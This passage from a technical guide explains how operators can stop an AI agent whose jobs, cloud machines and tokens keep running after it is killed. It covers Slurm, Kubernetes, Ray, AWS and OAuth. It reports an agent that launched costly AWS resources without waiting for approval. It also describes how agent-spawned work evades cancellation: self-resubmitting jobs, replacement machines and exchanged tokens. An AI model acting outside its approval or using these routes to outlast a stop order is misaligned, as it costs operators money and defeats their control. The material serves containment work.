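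An object can carry an owner reference, which names another object on which it depends. Kubernetes' *Garbage Collection* describes what can happen to the dependents when somebody deletes the owner:

| Deletion mode | What happens to the owner | What happens to the dependents |
|---|---|---|
| Background, the default | It disappears immediately | Kubernetes deletes them afterwards |
| Foreground | It stays visible, with a deletion mark | Kubernetes deletes those it knows about before the owner |
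| Orphan | It disappears | They remain |

With background deletion, a Job can disappear while its pod is still using a GPU. Foreground deletion gives better evidence that the pods are gone, because the Job normally stays visible until they are. It can still miss a dependent that another program creates during the deletion, since the garbage collector may not yet have it in its cache. The operator should therefore list the pods again afterwards.

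Finalizers can delay deletion. A finalizer is an entry in an object that keeps the object in existence until a controller finishes its clean-up. If that controller is broken, the object remains. An administrator can remove the entry by hand, but the object may then disappear while something outside the cluster, such as a cloud disk, still exists.

If the agent runs in a pod, a Job it creates has no owner reference to that pod unless the request includes one. Kubernetes adds these references automatically between objects that its own controllers create, but it handles an agent's request like any other API request. A harness could add the reference so that deleting the agent's pod would also delete its Jobs, provided they are in the same namespace, a named division of the cluster. The harness would still have to delete the pod, because a crash of the agent inside a surviving pod won't delete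 the Jobs.

A CronJob creates Jobs on a schedule. Suspending it prevents future runs but does not stop Jobs it has already created, so deleting it is the safer way to carry out a stop order.

To find the GPU a pod uses, the operator needs to know how the cluster allocates devices. Under the older method, a device plugin on each node reports the node's GPUs to the kubelet. The pod's specification sets the number of GPUs, and the kubelet and plugin choose which ones, so the operator can get the device IDs from the kubelet but not from the specification. The newer method uses a resource claim, an object whose status lists the allocated device and the pods that may use it. Kubernetes deletes an automatically created claim along with its pod, but a claim the agent created separately remains, and another pod can use it later.

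Kubernetes generally doesn't store the creator's account in a Job or pod. An object may list the programs that have changed its fields, but each program supplies its own name. The creator's account is in the audit log, together with the action, the object and the time. A cluster has this log only if an administrator has configured it. Searching it for the pod is also not enough, because the account that created the pod belongs to the Job controller. The operator has to follow the chain backwards:

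1. The kubelet or the resource claim shows which pod has the GPU.
2. The pod's owner reference names the Job.
3. The audit log shows which account created the Job.

If somebody deleted the Job in orphan mode, Kubernetes removed the reference that the second step needs.

### Ray

Ray is a framework for running Python programs across several machines. A Ray actor is a worker process that keeps data, such as a model loaded on a GPU, between calls. By default, an actor ends when the program that created it exits, so killing an agent's Ray program usually ends its actors too.

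A programmer can instead create an actor as "detached", so that it outlives its creator and keeps its GPU allocation until somebody kills it or the Ray cluster shuts down. This suits a model server that several programs use in turn. Ray can list its actors, including whether each is detached and the ID of the Ray job that created it. The operating system's process list is less useful for tracing the creator, because the worker processes normally run under the account that started the Ray cluster.

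A Ray cluster may run inside a Slurm job. Slurm then shows one job and one user, even if several agents have connected to Ray and created their own actors. Cancelling that job to end one agent's actor would also end the other agents' actors.

### Why survival is normally the right default

A training run can take days or weeks, far longer than most login sessions. Someone may close a laptop or lose a network connection, and an administrator may reboot the login node. If the run died each time, the user would lose the work since the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state. *scrontab (Slurm crontab)*, from the US supercomputing centre NERSC, describes this kind of resilience as an advantage of the centre's repeating jobs. They run on a pool of login nodes, so losing one node doesn't stop them. UCSB's *SLURM and crontab* also presents repeating jobs as a way to run work without being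 logged in.

A scheduler can't distinguish a deliberate shutdown of the agent from a crash, because in both cases the program that submitted the job stops responding. Crashes and lost connections are probably much more common, so a scheduler that cancelled jobs whenever this happened would mostly destroy work that people wanted. An operator who wants a job to end has to cancel it through the scheduler.

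Time limits help, but a job's limit usually counts from when it starts. A queued job with a 24-hour limit might start next Thursday and run until Friday. Slurm's deadline option removes a job that can no longer finish by a given time. With a six-hour limit and a midnight deadline, Slurm removes the job if it hasn't started by six in the evening.

If a job saves checkpoints often, cancelling it by mistake loses little work, so the operator can cancel when in doubt. A job without checkpoints may lose a week's work, so the operator can use Slurm to suspend it while finding out whose it is. Suspended processes keep their GPU handles and memory, so suspension doesn't withdraw their access to the hardware.

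### Shared accounts and separate ones

If ten agents submit jobs through one service account, Slurm's user field is the same for every job and doesn't show which agent submitted it. Labels such as the job name or WCKey help only if every program that submits jobs fills them in correctly, and a training script that submits a second job may well omit them.

Submitting a job as the human user improves accountability but doesn't show which agent started it. Determined AI's *HPC Launching Architecture* describes a launcher that transfers the job's files to the person who launched it and submits the job on that person's behalf, so the scheduler records a real person. If that person has three agents running, the scheduler records all three agents' jobs under the same person.

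If each agent has a separate account, jobs submitted by its other jobs also run under that account, however long the chain. The operator can list and cancel everything under that account, and can block new submissions without affecting other teams. In Kubernetes, a separate account makes the audit log useful for tracing the agent's requests, and a separate namespace gives the operator a single thing to delete. Once deletion starts, the API server refuses to create new objects in the namespace, including any late Jobs.

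Somebody has to create separate accounts on every node and remove them afterwards. Reusing an old account for a new agent would mix the two agents' records. A namespace doesn't contain cluster-wide objects, and a finalizer can delay its deletion. If the agent asks a peer agent to submit a job, the job will carry the peer's name.

### Closing path 4

The operator can handle the container in this order:

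1. Freeze the agent's control group so that it can't request more containers.
2. Identify the container from a label or from the ID in the agent's transcript, and save the output of `docker inspect`.
3. Check whether the container can reach the Docker socket. If it can, it may have requested containers of its own, so pause it and look for those too.
4. Remove the containers through Docker.
5. Check that no process from them still has a GPU open, and then kill the agent's group.

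If a container has no label and its ID isn't in the transcript, start times and commands may narrow the search, but two agents that run the same evaluation tools can produce containers that look identical.

### Closing path 5

Listing the queue and cancelling what appears there can miss a job. Unless the operator adds the `--ctld` option, `scancel` with a user filter fetches the list of jobs and then sends a separate cancellation for each match. Suppose the agent's training job has the ID 4817 and submits its next stage when it finishes the current one:

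| Time | Operator | Cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | `scancel` fetches the list, which contains only 4817 | 4817 is running |
| 10:00:01 | | 4817 submits 4818 |
| 10:00:02 | `scancel` cancels 4817 | 4818 is waiting in the queue |

With the `--ctld` option, the controller finds the matching jobs itself after a single request. This leaves less time for a new job to appear, but job 4817 can still submit one between the request to terminate and the kill signal. Long training jobs often use that interval to save a checkpoint and submit their own continuation, so this can happen without bad luck or bad intent.

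The operator can avoid the race by blocking submissions before listing the queue. If the agent has its own Slurm user and the site enforces submission limits, the steps are:

1. Set the user's limit on submitted jobs to zero. The controller then refuses new jobs from that user, whether they come from the agent, a running job or the script in path 7.
2. Save the full record of each job, including the submitting node and session.
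3. As an administrator, place a hold on all pending jobs. A hold keeps a dependent job from starting when a cancellation satisfies its condition. If the operator placed the hold through the agent's own account, one of the agent's jobs could release it.
4. Cancel the pending and repeating jobs, and then the running ones.
5. Wait until the controller shows no jobs for that user, including those still completing, and check the list again.

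If the agent used the shared account, a limit of zero would block all ten agents. The operator can use the job ID that `sbatch` returned, which should be in the transcript, to look for jobs submitted from that job's nodes while it was running. The session ID may help separate them from other jobs on those nodes. The operator should repeat the search after each cancellation until it finds no more jobs. Doubtful jobs should be held or suspended until their owners respond.

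A site can also make such chains less likely. Slurm lets an administrator list the nodes from which users may submit jobs to a given part of the cluster, and by default it allows all nodes. Limiting the list to login nodes would prevent job 4817 from submitting job 4818 directly, but it would also break legitimate training jobs that continue by submitting a follow-up job.

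## Which cloud resources keep running after the agent has stopped?

The cloud machine in path 6 runs in a provider's data centre, where neither the kernel on the agent's server nor the cluster's scheduler can stop it. The agent created it with a single request to the provider's control interface, called `RunInstances` on Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest provider. AWS starts the machine, lists it under the team's account and charges for it until somebody terminates it. AWS doesn't monitor the program that sent the request, so the machine keeps running after the agent is killed. Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure offer similar machines, roles and logs under other names.

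### Machines that come back

A single virtual machine is easy to stop or terminate once the operator has found it. Stopping it frees the processor and GPU but keeps the disk, and anyone with permission can start it again. Terminating it deletes the machine.

An agent can also create an Auto Scaling group, which keeps a set number of machines running (the "desired capacity"). When a machine in the group becomes unhealthy, the group launches a new one from its current settings, according to AWS's *Health checks for instances in an Auto Scaling group*. AWS's *About the health checks for your Auto Scaling group* lists "stopped" and "terminated" among the states that lead to replacement, so a deliberate shutdown also triggers one. An operator who terminates the agent's machine may therefore get another a few minutes later, with an ID that appears nowhere in the agent's transcript.

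AWS documents a command that terminates a machine in a group without reducing the group's desired capacity, so the group will replace the machine. The operator could instead detach the machine from the group, but it would keep running.

Other services replace machines too. Spectral's *Ensure that EC2Fleet of type maintain has ReplaceUnhealthyInstances set to true*, a security vendor's guide, describes fleets that check their machines every two minutes and can replace unhealthy ones. AWS sells spare capacity cheaply as Spot machines, which it can take back at short notice. If the agent made a persistent Spot request, terminating the machine leaves the request open, and AWS may launch another machine to fill it.

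A function is code that the provider runs when an event occurs, such as the arrival of a file in storage. Between events it has no running process, so a search for processes won't find it. Functions normally run on ordinary processors, but a function with the right permissions can start a GPU machine. An agent that uses Spot machines might reasonably write a function that starts a replacement whenever one shuts down. If the operator then terminated a machine, the function would start another.

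A scheduled rule can start a function or a machine at a set time, like a cron entry that needs no server. Disabling a trigger like this doesn't end a run already in progress. On Lambda, AWS's service for functions, a run can last up to 15 minutes, though AWS has raised the limit to 90 minutes for some runs on one type of Lambda service.

| What the agent created | What causes a new machine or run | What to change before terminating machines |
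|---|---|---|
| Auto Scaling group | Too few healthy machines | Set the minimum, desired and maximum sizes to zero |
| Persistent Spot request | The machine ends while the request is open | Cancel the request |
| Function | An event, such as a machine shutting down | Disable the trigger and block new runs |
| Scheduled rule | The set time arrives | Disable the rule |

### Why a machine can have more permission than its creator

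The agent gave its cloud machine a role with its own permissions. Programs on the machine get credentials for that role from the metadata service, which the provider makes available at a fixed local address:

1. The agent sends `RunInstances` with a machine type, a start-up script and the name of a role.
2. AWS checks that the agent may start the machine and may pass that role to it.
3. The machine starts and runs the script.
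4. A program on the machine requests credentials from the metadata service, which returns a temporary set with an expiry time.
5. Before that set expires, the program fetches another.

The last step repeats for as long as the machine runs and keeps its role. Deleting the agent's own key does not stop it, because the machine never uses that key. Any program on the machine that can reach the address can usually get the same credentials, so the role works as ambient authority for the whole machine.

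The check in step 2 uses a permission called `iam:PassRole`. It controls which roles the agent may hand to a service, but the agent doesn't need to have the role's permissions itself. Suppose the team keeps its training data in cloud storage and lets only a role named "trainer" read it:

| Action | Agent's role | "Trainer" role |
|---|---|---|
| Start a GPU machine | Yes | No |
| Pass "trainer" to a new machine | Yes | No |
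| Read the training data | No | Yes |

The agent can't open the data directly, but it can start a machine as "trainer" with a script that reads the data and sends back a summary. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the agent has authority over the data without permission to read it. This can be good design, since the agent never handles the data's credentials. But if an administrator lets the agent pass any role to a machine, the agent can choose the most powerful role that virtual machines may use, perhaps one that can create more machines and roles.

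An operator who reads only the agent's permissions will underestimate what its machine can do. Withdrawing the agent's right to pass roles doesn't help with existing machines, because AWS checks that right when a machine is launched.

### Following the activity log

The provider's activity log is the best starting point for listing the resources the agent created. AWS's log, CloudTrail, records who made a request, when, from which address and with what parameters. For a new machine, it also records the ID that AWS assigned. AWS doesn't log the passing of a role as a separate event, so the operator has to look for the role in the launch request or the template it used.

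Searching for the agent's identity finds only its direct requests. When an Auto Scaling group launches a replacement, the log names the service's role as the caller. When a scheduled rule starts a machine, the log names the rule's role. The operator has to extend the search in stages:

1. Find everything the agent's identity created, including groups, functions, rules and roles.
2. Search for requests by those creations. A machine's requests appear under its role with the machine's ID as the session name, and a function's requests carry the function's name.
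3. Read each group's activity history for the machines it launched.
4. Repeat for anything new until the search finds nothing more.

To find the agent's requests in CloudTrail's built-in event history, the operator has to search each of AWS's more than 30 regions separately, because the history shows only one region at a time. It keeps entries for 90 days. Entries usually arrive within minutes, but AWS doesn't guarantee this, so a search made immediately after the stop order can miss the agent's last request. The log also omits many routine operations by default, including individual runs of a function.

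A source identity is a label, such as "agent-17", that helps trace an agent from one role to another. The operator's login system can attach it when giving the agent a role. If the agent uses that role to assume a second role, the label appears in the log entries for both, and the agent can't change it during the session. A session name is less reliable, because whoever assumes the next role can choose a new one.

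The label has to be present from the first role, and every later role has to permit it, or the switch to that role fails. The label doesn't carry over to the cloud machine, because the metadata service there supplies credentials from a new session that AWS itself started. For path 6, the operator therefore has to use the machine's ID to link that session to the agent.

### Tags, inventories and the bill

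A tag is a label stored with a resource. An administrator can write a policy that blocks any launch without a tag naming the agent, which makes the agent's machines easy to list. The list can still be incomplete because some resources don't accept tags, machines in a group get the group's tags only if the group is set to pass them on, and an agent with permission to edit tags can remove them. AWS can add its own "created by" tag, but only to some resources, and the tag appears only in billing data.

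An inventory lists resources whether or not they have a tag. AWS offers Config and Resource Explorer, but each covers only the resource types it supports and the regions where an administrator has set it up. An inventory may not show who created a resource, and some entries may be out of date. AWS's *Why is the Amazon ECS container instance that I terminated still registered* explains how a container cluster can still list a machine that no longer exists.

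The team's list of virtual machines can also miss hardware that is still running, which is a more serious error for a stop order. Some managed services, such as the model-training service SageMaker, run their machines in accounts that AWS controls. A GPU training job on SageMaker doesn't appear in the team's list, so the operator has to check SageMaker's own list of jobs.

Using AI models through the cloud may not create any resource. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that attackers stole access keys from a small agency's cloud machine and ran up $14,000 in model charges in one day, when the agency normally paid $10 to $15 a month. A search for new machines would not have detected this use.

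Those charges did appear on the bill, which covers all regions and is a good way to find a region the operator forgot to search. But InfoQ says AWS's cost data can be delayed by up to 24 hours, compared with minutes for the activity log. Budget alerts use the delayed data, and Kelly, who writes for Waxell, a company that sells controls for agents, quotes AWS documentation saying that budget information typically updates every 8 to 12 hours. The bill also leaves out anything free, which may include a rule that will start a machine next week.

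TechTarget's *AWS launches FinOps agent, expands Bedrock cost tracking* (2026) describes an AWS preview tool that uses CloudTrail to trace a change in cost to the user or role that caused it. If several agents share a role, the tool can trace the change only to that role.

### A bill of $6,531 in a day

A case from May 2026 shows how far an agent's plan can differ from what it creates. DN42 is a network on which hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure. On 9 May, an account that described itself as an AI agent asked its volunteers to register it so that it could index the network. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reproduces the request, in which the agent gave a deadline of the following week because its AWS key would expire then.

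The agent planned to scan the network using five AWS machines, each with 48 virtual processors, along with load balancers and functions, and it created them without waiting for approval. About a day later its operator wrote, in a message Kelly quotes, "i have stopped the agent, the cost too high and much charges on card". An email to the network's mailing list then gave the bill as $6,531.30 and requested donations. The operator later said that AWS had reduced the bill to $1,894.

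The operator said the agent had deployed the same CloudFormation template repeatedly. Such a template describes a set of resources that AWS creates together as a "stack". Deploying a template again under the same stack name normally updates the existing stack, so the agent presumably used a new name each time and got a new set of machines.

The size of the bill fits this explanation. Five such machines would cost about $250 a day at AWS's ordinary Virginia price of roughly two dollars an hour each. Load balancers and network traffic would add to that, but duplicates could easily account for much of the rest. An operator relying on the agent's plan would have looked for five machines, and deleting only the latest stack would have left the earlier stacks running.

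Kelly points out that outsiders cannot verify the original request or the email, so the story depends on Lan Tian's account and the operator's statements. It is unclear whether the operator had set budget alerts. The quoted message mentions stopping the agent but not deleting the machines, and the key's expiry the following week would not have deleted them.

### A separate account for each agent

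All these methods try to separate one agent's resources from everyone else's. If each agent has its own cloud account, most of that work is unnecessary, because everything in the account comes from the agent or its administrators, including untagged machines, replacements launched by a group and resources created by a function. Google Cloud's nearest equivalent to an account is a project.

InfoQ recommends a dedicated account for each agent workload, partly because an administrator can then block expensive machine types without affecting anyone else. On AWS, the administrator does this with a service control policy, which limits what the account's users and roles may do. The same kind of policy can restrict the agent to one or two regions, which makes the search much shorter. However, these policies don't apply to the special roles that AWS services use for their own work, including the one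 that Auto Scaling uses to launch machines, so the operator still has to set each Auto Scaling group to zero machines.

Separate accounts take some effort to run:

- A new account may have a quota of zero GPU machines, and a request to raise it can take days.
- Training data, networks and software often belong to other accounts, so an administrator has to grant access across accounts. If the agent can assume a role elsewhere, it can create resources there too.
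- Somebody has to empty and close each account afterwards. Tools such as the open-source aws-nuke can delete an account's contents, but only the types of resource they support.

Giving an agent its own cloud account is probably too much work if the agent makes only one short request. It is easier to justify if the agent can start GPU machines, since a few forgotten ones could quickly cost more than the setup. A team can also keep a pool of accounts with quotas already in place, provided it empties each account before another agent uses it.

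### Closing path 6

The operator has to disable whatever can create machines before terminating the machines themselves. Suppose the agent worked in an account that several teams share:

1. Block all further requests by the agent's cloud identity. Otherwise the agent, or a script using its credentials, can undo the later steps.
2. Save the log entries, the start-up script, the role's permissions and the settings of any groups. If the team may need the machine's data, copy its disk now, because the next steps may delete it.
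3. Block the cloud machine's role. If other machines share the role, write the rule so that it applies only to the session named after this machine's ID.
4. Disable the agent's scheduled rules and function triggers in every region, block new runs of its functions, and block the roles those functions use. A run that has already started then can't create anything through its role.
5. Cancel persistent Spot requests, delete fleets and set the agent's Auto Scaling groups to zero. A group will then terminate its own machines, as AWS explains in its advice on unexpected terminations.
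6. Terminate any machines that remain. If the agent used CloudFormation, delete every stack it created, and check for resources that a template told AWS to keep.
7. After the log has had time to catch up, search every region again. Check the bill the next day for charges that nobody can explain.

Step 3 comes before disabling the triggers because the machine may have permission to enable them again. In the worked example, the agent created only one machine and no group, so steps 4 and 5 may find nothing. The operator should still carry out both steps, because the machine has had its own role all afternoon and the agent's transcript won't show what the machine created.

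If the agent had its own account, the operator could apply a service control policy first and then treat everything in the account as a candidate for deletion. In the shared account, a machine that no tag or log entry links to the agent may belong to another team. The operator can stop such a machine while looking for its owner, which frees the GPU but keeps the disk. Stopping the machine interrupts any work in progress, and if it belongs to an Auto Scaling group, the group will replace it.

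## What does revoking a token stop, and what does it leave?

The script in path 7 has a copy of a one-hour token, and the operator can't tell how many other copies exist. But all the copies are the same string, so the operator doesn't have to find them if the service that accepts the token starts refusing it. Whether the service can refuse the token before it expires depends on how it checks tokens.

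### Looked-up and self-contained tokens

Many services use OAuth 2.0, a family of standards for issuing and accepting tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes two ways to build a token. A looked-up token refers to a record that the issuer keeps, so the service has to ask the issuer about the token each time a program presents it. A self-contained token carries its permissions and expiry time in its text, normally with the issuer's signature, so the service can check it without contacting the issuer.

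When a service looks up tokens with the issuer, a token marked as revoked fails the next lookup. A service that checks self-contained tokens without contacting the issuer cannot detect the revocation. According to *Revoking Access*, an online guide to OAuth, the only option in that case is to wait for the tokens to expire and stop the program from getting new ones. But if the service can store a little information, the issuer can send it a list of revoked token IDs to check.

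### What an OAuth revocation request does

An OAuth program often has an access token, which it presents to the service, and a refresh token, which it presents only to the issuer to get the next access token. To revoke either token, the program sends it to the issuer along with the program's credentials. The issuer checks that the token belongs to that program and invalidates it.

This leaves several gaps for an operator with a stop order:

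- Lodderstedt and colleagues require issuers to support revocation of refresh tokens, but only recommend it for access tokens.
- The request has to contain the token itself. If the harness removes secrets from its transcripts, the operator may know that a token exists and still be unable to name it to the issuer.
- Revoking an access token may leave the refresh token working. It is better to revoke the refresh token, because an issuer that can revoke access tokens should then also invalidate all those based on the same grant.
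- Some of the issuer's servers may learn of the revocation later than others.

A successful reply is also weak evidence that a token has been revoked. The issuer sends the same reply, code 200, for a token it doesn't recognise, because the requesting program could do nothing useful with an error. AuthHero, a login server, answers requests to revoke access tokens with a 200 but doesn't look the tokens up, because they are self-contained and it doesn't store them. The standard has an error code for this situation, so an operator might reasonably take the 200 as confirmation.

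### What introspection adds

*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardised the lookup, in which the service sends the token to the issuer and the issuer replies that it is active or inactive. For an active token, the reply can include the program that received it, the user who authorised it, its ID, when it was issued and when it expires. For an inactive one, the issuer shouldn't give a reason, so the operator can't tell from the reply whether somebody revoked the token or it expired.

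A service may cache the reply to save time. If it cached "active" just before the revocation, it may keep accepting the token until the cached reply expires. Richer forbids caching a reply beyond the token's own expiry time and suggests that highly sensitive services disable caching.

The lookups can also help with tracing, because Richer allows the service to include extra details in them, such as the caller's network address. An issuer that logs these can show the operator which computers have used the token, although a computer with an unused copy won't appear.

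The standard doesn't specify what a service should do when it can't reach the issuer to check a token. Accepting tokens anyway would let the script continue during an outage, while refusing them would block every client.

### Withdrawing cloud credentials by date

Temporary credentials for an AWS role session last one hour by default, and an administrator can allow up to 12 hours, according to AWS. AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* explains that nobody can revoke the credentials after AWS issues them, but that AWS checks their permissions at each request. The operator can therefore deny every request made with the credentials while they remain valid.

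AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes how to revoke all of a role's active sessions. If the operator chooses "Revoke active sessions" at 16:00:00, AWS adds a policy to the role that denies every action to sessions issued before about 16:00:30. The extra half-minute covers sessions that begin while the policy is still spreading through AWS.

The rule depends only on the date, so every person and program with a current session in that role loses access, including any other agents that share it. AWS warns that users may lose unsaved work. They can continue by starting new sessions, but AWS's command-line tool keeps using its cached credentials until somebody deletes them or they expire.

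The stopped agent's programs can start new sessions too if they still have permission to take on the role, so the operator has to remove that permission first. The rule also doesn't cover the newer credentials that the cloud machine in path 6 keeps fetching, or long-term keys, which have no session date. AWS doesn't allow this procedure for the roles its own services use.

An operator can avoid disrupting the other nine agents by denying one session instead. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* gives rules that match a session's name or its source identity, the label that stays with an agent as it moves between roles. The operator should write an explicit denial, because a storage area's own policy can still grant the session access after the role's permissions are removed.

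AWS has a more precise control for delegations that give a software vendor temporary access to a customer's account. According to AWS's *Revoke Temporary delegation access*, the customer can end a single vendor's session, which interrupts any work using it. This doesn't work if the account's root user, its most powerful login, approved the request.

### Tokens exchanged for other tokens

A program can also use one token to get another. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines a request in which a program sends the issuer a token for the party it represents, and may add a token that identifies the program itself. The issuer can reply with a token that names only the represented party (impersonation) or one that names both that party and the program (delegation).

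A delegation token can record several steps. If the agent passed access to the script, and the script is now acting for the team, the token could contain:

```
{ "sub": "team",
  "act": { "sub": "script",
           "act": { "sub": "agent-17" } } }
```

The outer "act" entry names the current actor, and the inner one names an earlier actor. These entries are one route through what Surapani and colleagues call a delegation graph, the full record of who passed authority to whom. They may not be reliable evidence. The draft *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier actors are "informational only" and that the standard doesn't define how to preserve or validate the path. It proposes six formats for doing so. A separate draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), proposes a way to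 record actors consistently across different types of token.

Revoking a token does not necessarily affect a new token obtained in exchange for it. Jones and colleagues explain that an exchange creates no "tight linkage" between the two, and that whether revoking one also revokes the other depends on the system. The issuer takes part in every exchange, so if it logged them all, it could still revoke the original token and every token derived from it.

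The one-hour limit on the token in path 7 therefore may not end access after an hour. If the issuer doesn't require a program to identify itself, anyone with a copy of the token can exchange it for a new one, and the standard doesn't require the new token to expire when the old one does.

### Tokens that a holder can narrow alone

A macaroon is a token whose holder can make a more limited version of it without contacting the issuer. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced the design for cloud services. Each macaroon contains an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a single code that protects them both. The code is computed with HMAC, a function that combines a key with a text so that nobody can work back from the result to the key.

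1. The issuer has a secret key *k*. For a macaroon with the identifier *id*, it computes *t*<sub>0</sub> = HMAC(*k*, *id*) and gives the agent *id* and *t*<sub>0</sub>.
2. The agent adds the caveat *c*<sub>1</sub>, "read results only", and computes *t*<sub>1</sub> = HMAC(*t*<sub>0</sub>, *c*<sub>1</sub>).
3. The agent sends the script *id*, *c*<sub>1</sub> and *t*<sub>1</sub>, but not *t*<sub>0</sub>.
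4. The script can add a caveat *c*<sub>2</sub> in the same way, using *t*<sub>1</sub> as the key, and pass the result to another program.
5. When a program presents the macaroon, the issuer starts from *k*, recomputes the whole chain and checks every caveat.

The script can't remove the "read results only" restriction, because it would need *t*<sub>0</sub>, which it can't compute from *t*<sub>1</sub>. This makes a macaroon safer to share than an ordinary bearer token, which gives all its permissions to anyone who holds it.

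However, the issuer takes no part in steps 2 to 4. It can't detect a narrower macaroon until somebody presents it, and even then the caveats don't have to name the program that made it or the one using it. The issuer therefore has no list of holders. The agent could keep its own list, but the list would be incomplete if the script passed on a narrower macaroon without notifying the agent.

According to MDWiki's *Macaroons (computer science)*, the issuer can either cancel everything derived from its secret key or block particular macaroons. Blocking *id* cuts off the agent, the script and every later holder at once. To cut off only the script and the holders after it, the issuer could refuse any chain that produces *t*<sub>1</sub>, but someone would first have to tell it what *t*<sub>1</sub> is.

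Expiry is easier to rely on with macaroons than with exchanged tokens. Madden (2024) explains in slides on the design that a macaroon used as an OAuth token expires at the earliest of its original expiry time and any that holders have added. A derived macaroon therefore can't outlive the original. Madden also lists the lack of a standard as a reason not to use macaroons.

| How a program gets the new token | Does the issuer see it happen? | Does revoking the original end it? | Can it outlast the original? |
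|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a bearer token | No | Yes, it is the same token | No |
| Exchanges one token for another | Yes | Only if the issuer links them | Yes, if the issuer allows it |
| Adds a caveat to a macaroon | No | Yes, if the issuer blocks the identifier | No |

### How long access can last

A lease is a grant that ends unless somebody renews it. Short-lived access tokens work like leases when a program has to keep getting new ones. If the operator blocks renewals and token exchanges when the stop order is given, they can easily calculate the longest time that any remaining access could last.

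In the worst case, a self-contained token with lifetime *L* keeps working for *L* + *ε* after the stop order, where *ε* is how far the service's clock may lag behind the issuer's. This happens if the issuer created the token immediately before the order. A looked-up token that the operator revokes can keep working for up to *P* + *C*, where *P* is the time the revocation takes to reach all the issuer's servers and *C* is how long the service caches a reply.

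| Design | Calculation | Longest remaining access |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contained, one hour, clock up to 1 minute slow | 60 min + 1 min | 61 minutes |
| Self-contained, five minutes, same clock | 5 min + 1 min | 6 minutes |
| Looked up, 10 seconds to spread, replies cached for 5 minutes | 10 s + 5 min | 5 minutes 10 seconds |
| Looked up, 10 seconds to spread, no cache | 10 s + 0 | 10 seconds |

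Suppose the issuer created the token in path 7 at 15:40 and the stop order arrives at 16:00. If the token is self-contained, the script could use it until 16:41. If the operator doesn't block exchanges and somebody makes one at 16:39 for another one-hour token, access could last until 17:40. Another exchange could extend it again.

Shorter lifetimes reduce the wait for a token to expire but require more renewals. A five-minute token needs twelve times as many renewals as a one-hour token, and each renewal fails if the program can't reach the issuer.

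### Heartbeats from the parent agent

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes a way to reduce the wait to seconds without contacting an issuer. A parent agent creates credentials for its sub-agents and then regularly signs a short message, called a heartbeat, that contains the number of the current time interval. A sub-agent's credential works only with a recent heartbeat from its parent. When the parent stops, it sends no more heartbeats, and the credentials stop working once the last one is no longer recent. Nobody has to find the sub-agents or send them a message.

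To use a service, the sub-agent first receives a random number from it. The sub-agent signs this number together with the latest heartbeat. The service then checks that:

1. the heartbeat isn't too old, according to the service's own clock;
2. the parent's signature on it is genuine, using a public key that the service stored earlier;
3. the sub-agent's credential belongs to that parent;
4. the sub-agent's own signature is genuine.

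If heartbeats come every *Δ* seconds and the service accepts them up to an age of *W* seconds, access ends within *W* + *Δ* + *ε* seconds after the parent stops, where *ε* is the clock error. Deochake recommends an interval of 10 seconds and a maximum age of 30 seconds. If the parent signs the heartbeat for interval 100 just as that interval begins, then stops immediately, the service accepts the heartbeat during intervals 100 to 103, which is 40 seconds plus any clock error.

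With these settings, Deochake measured 39.2 seconds. In another test, five GPT-4o-mini workers kept making tool calls after the operator killed their parent. With ordinary one-hour tokens, they made 175 more calls in the 44.7 seconds of the test, and their tokens were still valid. With heartbeats and a bound of 20 seconds, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. A worker prompted to ignore authentication errors kept trying, but all ten attempts failed the check.

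Heartbeats also limit how long copied credentials work. In a simulated theft, the real sub-agent and the thief could both use the service until they lost access 13.2 seconds after the parent's revocation.

Deochake's headline 90-fold improvement over OAuth compares 40 seconds with the lifetime of a one-hour token that nobody can revoke. The improvement over a five-minute token is 7.5-fold, and a service that looks up every token without a cache may be faster than heartbeats while its connection works. One test with three levels of agents took 8.16 seconds, which exceeds the stated bound of 8, but Deochake counts it as passed. Most tests ran on one workstation, with simulated networks, so they don't show how heartbeats would spread between distant data centres.

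The guarantee also depends on several conditions:

- The service's clock is close to the parent's.
- The service already has the parent's public key.
- Nobody has stolen the parent's signing key. Deochake assumes protected hardware for it, because a thief could sign heartbeats indefinitely.
- The stop order really ends the heartbeats. If a separate process signs them and the operator kills only the harness, the sub-agents keep their access.
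- Every service the sub-agents use makes the check. A scheduler that accepts ordinary passwords would still take their jobs.

In deeper hierarchies, the service has to check more than the immediate parent. Otherwise a coordinator could keep signing heartbeats for its workers after the root agent had stopped. Deochake tested four levels and notes that the number of signatures to check grows with depth.

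### When a lost connection stops good work

A service can't distinguish a stopped parent from one whose heartbeats aren't getting through. With the recommended settings, if no heartbeats arrive for about 40 seconds, every sub-agent stops, including those doing work that people want. Deochake calls this unacceptable for mission-critical workflows, but prefers it to letting a rogue agent continue.

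Losing an occasional heartbeat matters less. In a simulation with 100 sub-agents where 10% of heartbeats were lost, the service refused only 0.15% of legitimate attempts, because a sub-agent has to miss four heartbeats in a row before it is refused. Accepting heartbeats only up to 10 seconds old raised the refusal rate to 1.11%. An operator can make refusals rarer by accepting older heartbeats or giving sub-agents some in advance, but both let access last longer after a stop. Sending heartbeats over two separate routes avoids that trade-off.

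A false stop is probably better than 40 extra minutes of access for a sub-agent that deletes files or rents machines, but it could waste a day's work for the detached training run in path 1. The operator could require heartbeats for requests that start new work and let a run that has already started continue without them.

### Work that the service has already accepted

A service normally checks a token when a request arrives. Suppose that at 15:59 the script requests a three-hour GPU job to convert all the saved results to another format. The service accepts the token and starts the job. If the operator revokes the token at 16:00, the service will refuse the script's next request, but the job may continue until 18:59 because it doesn't need to present the token again.

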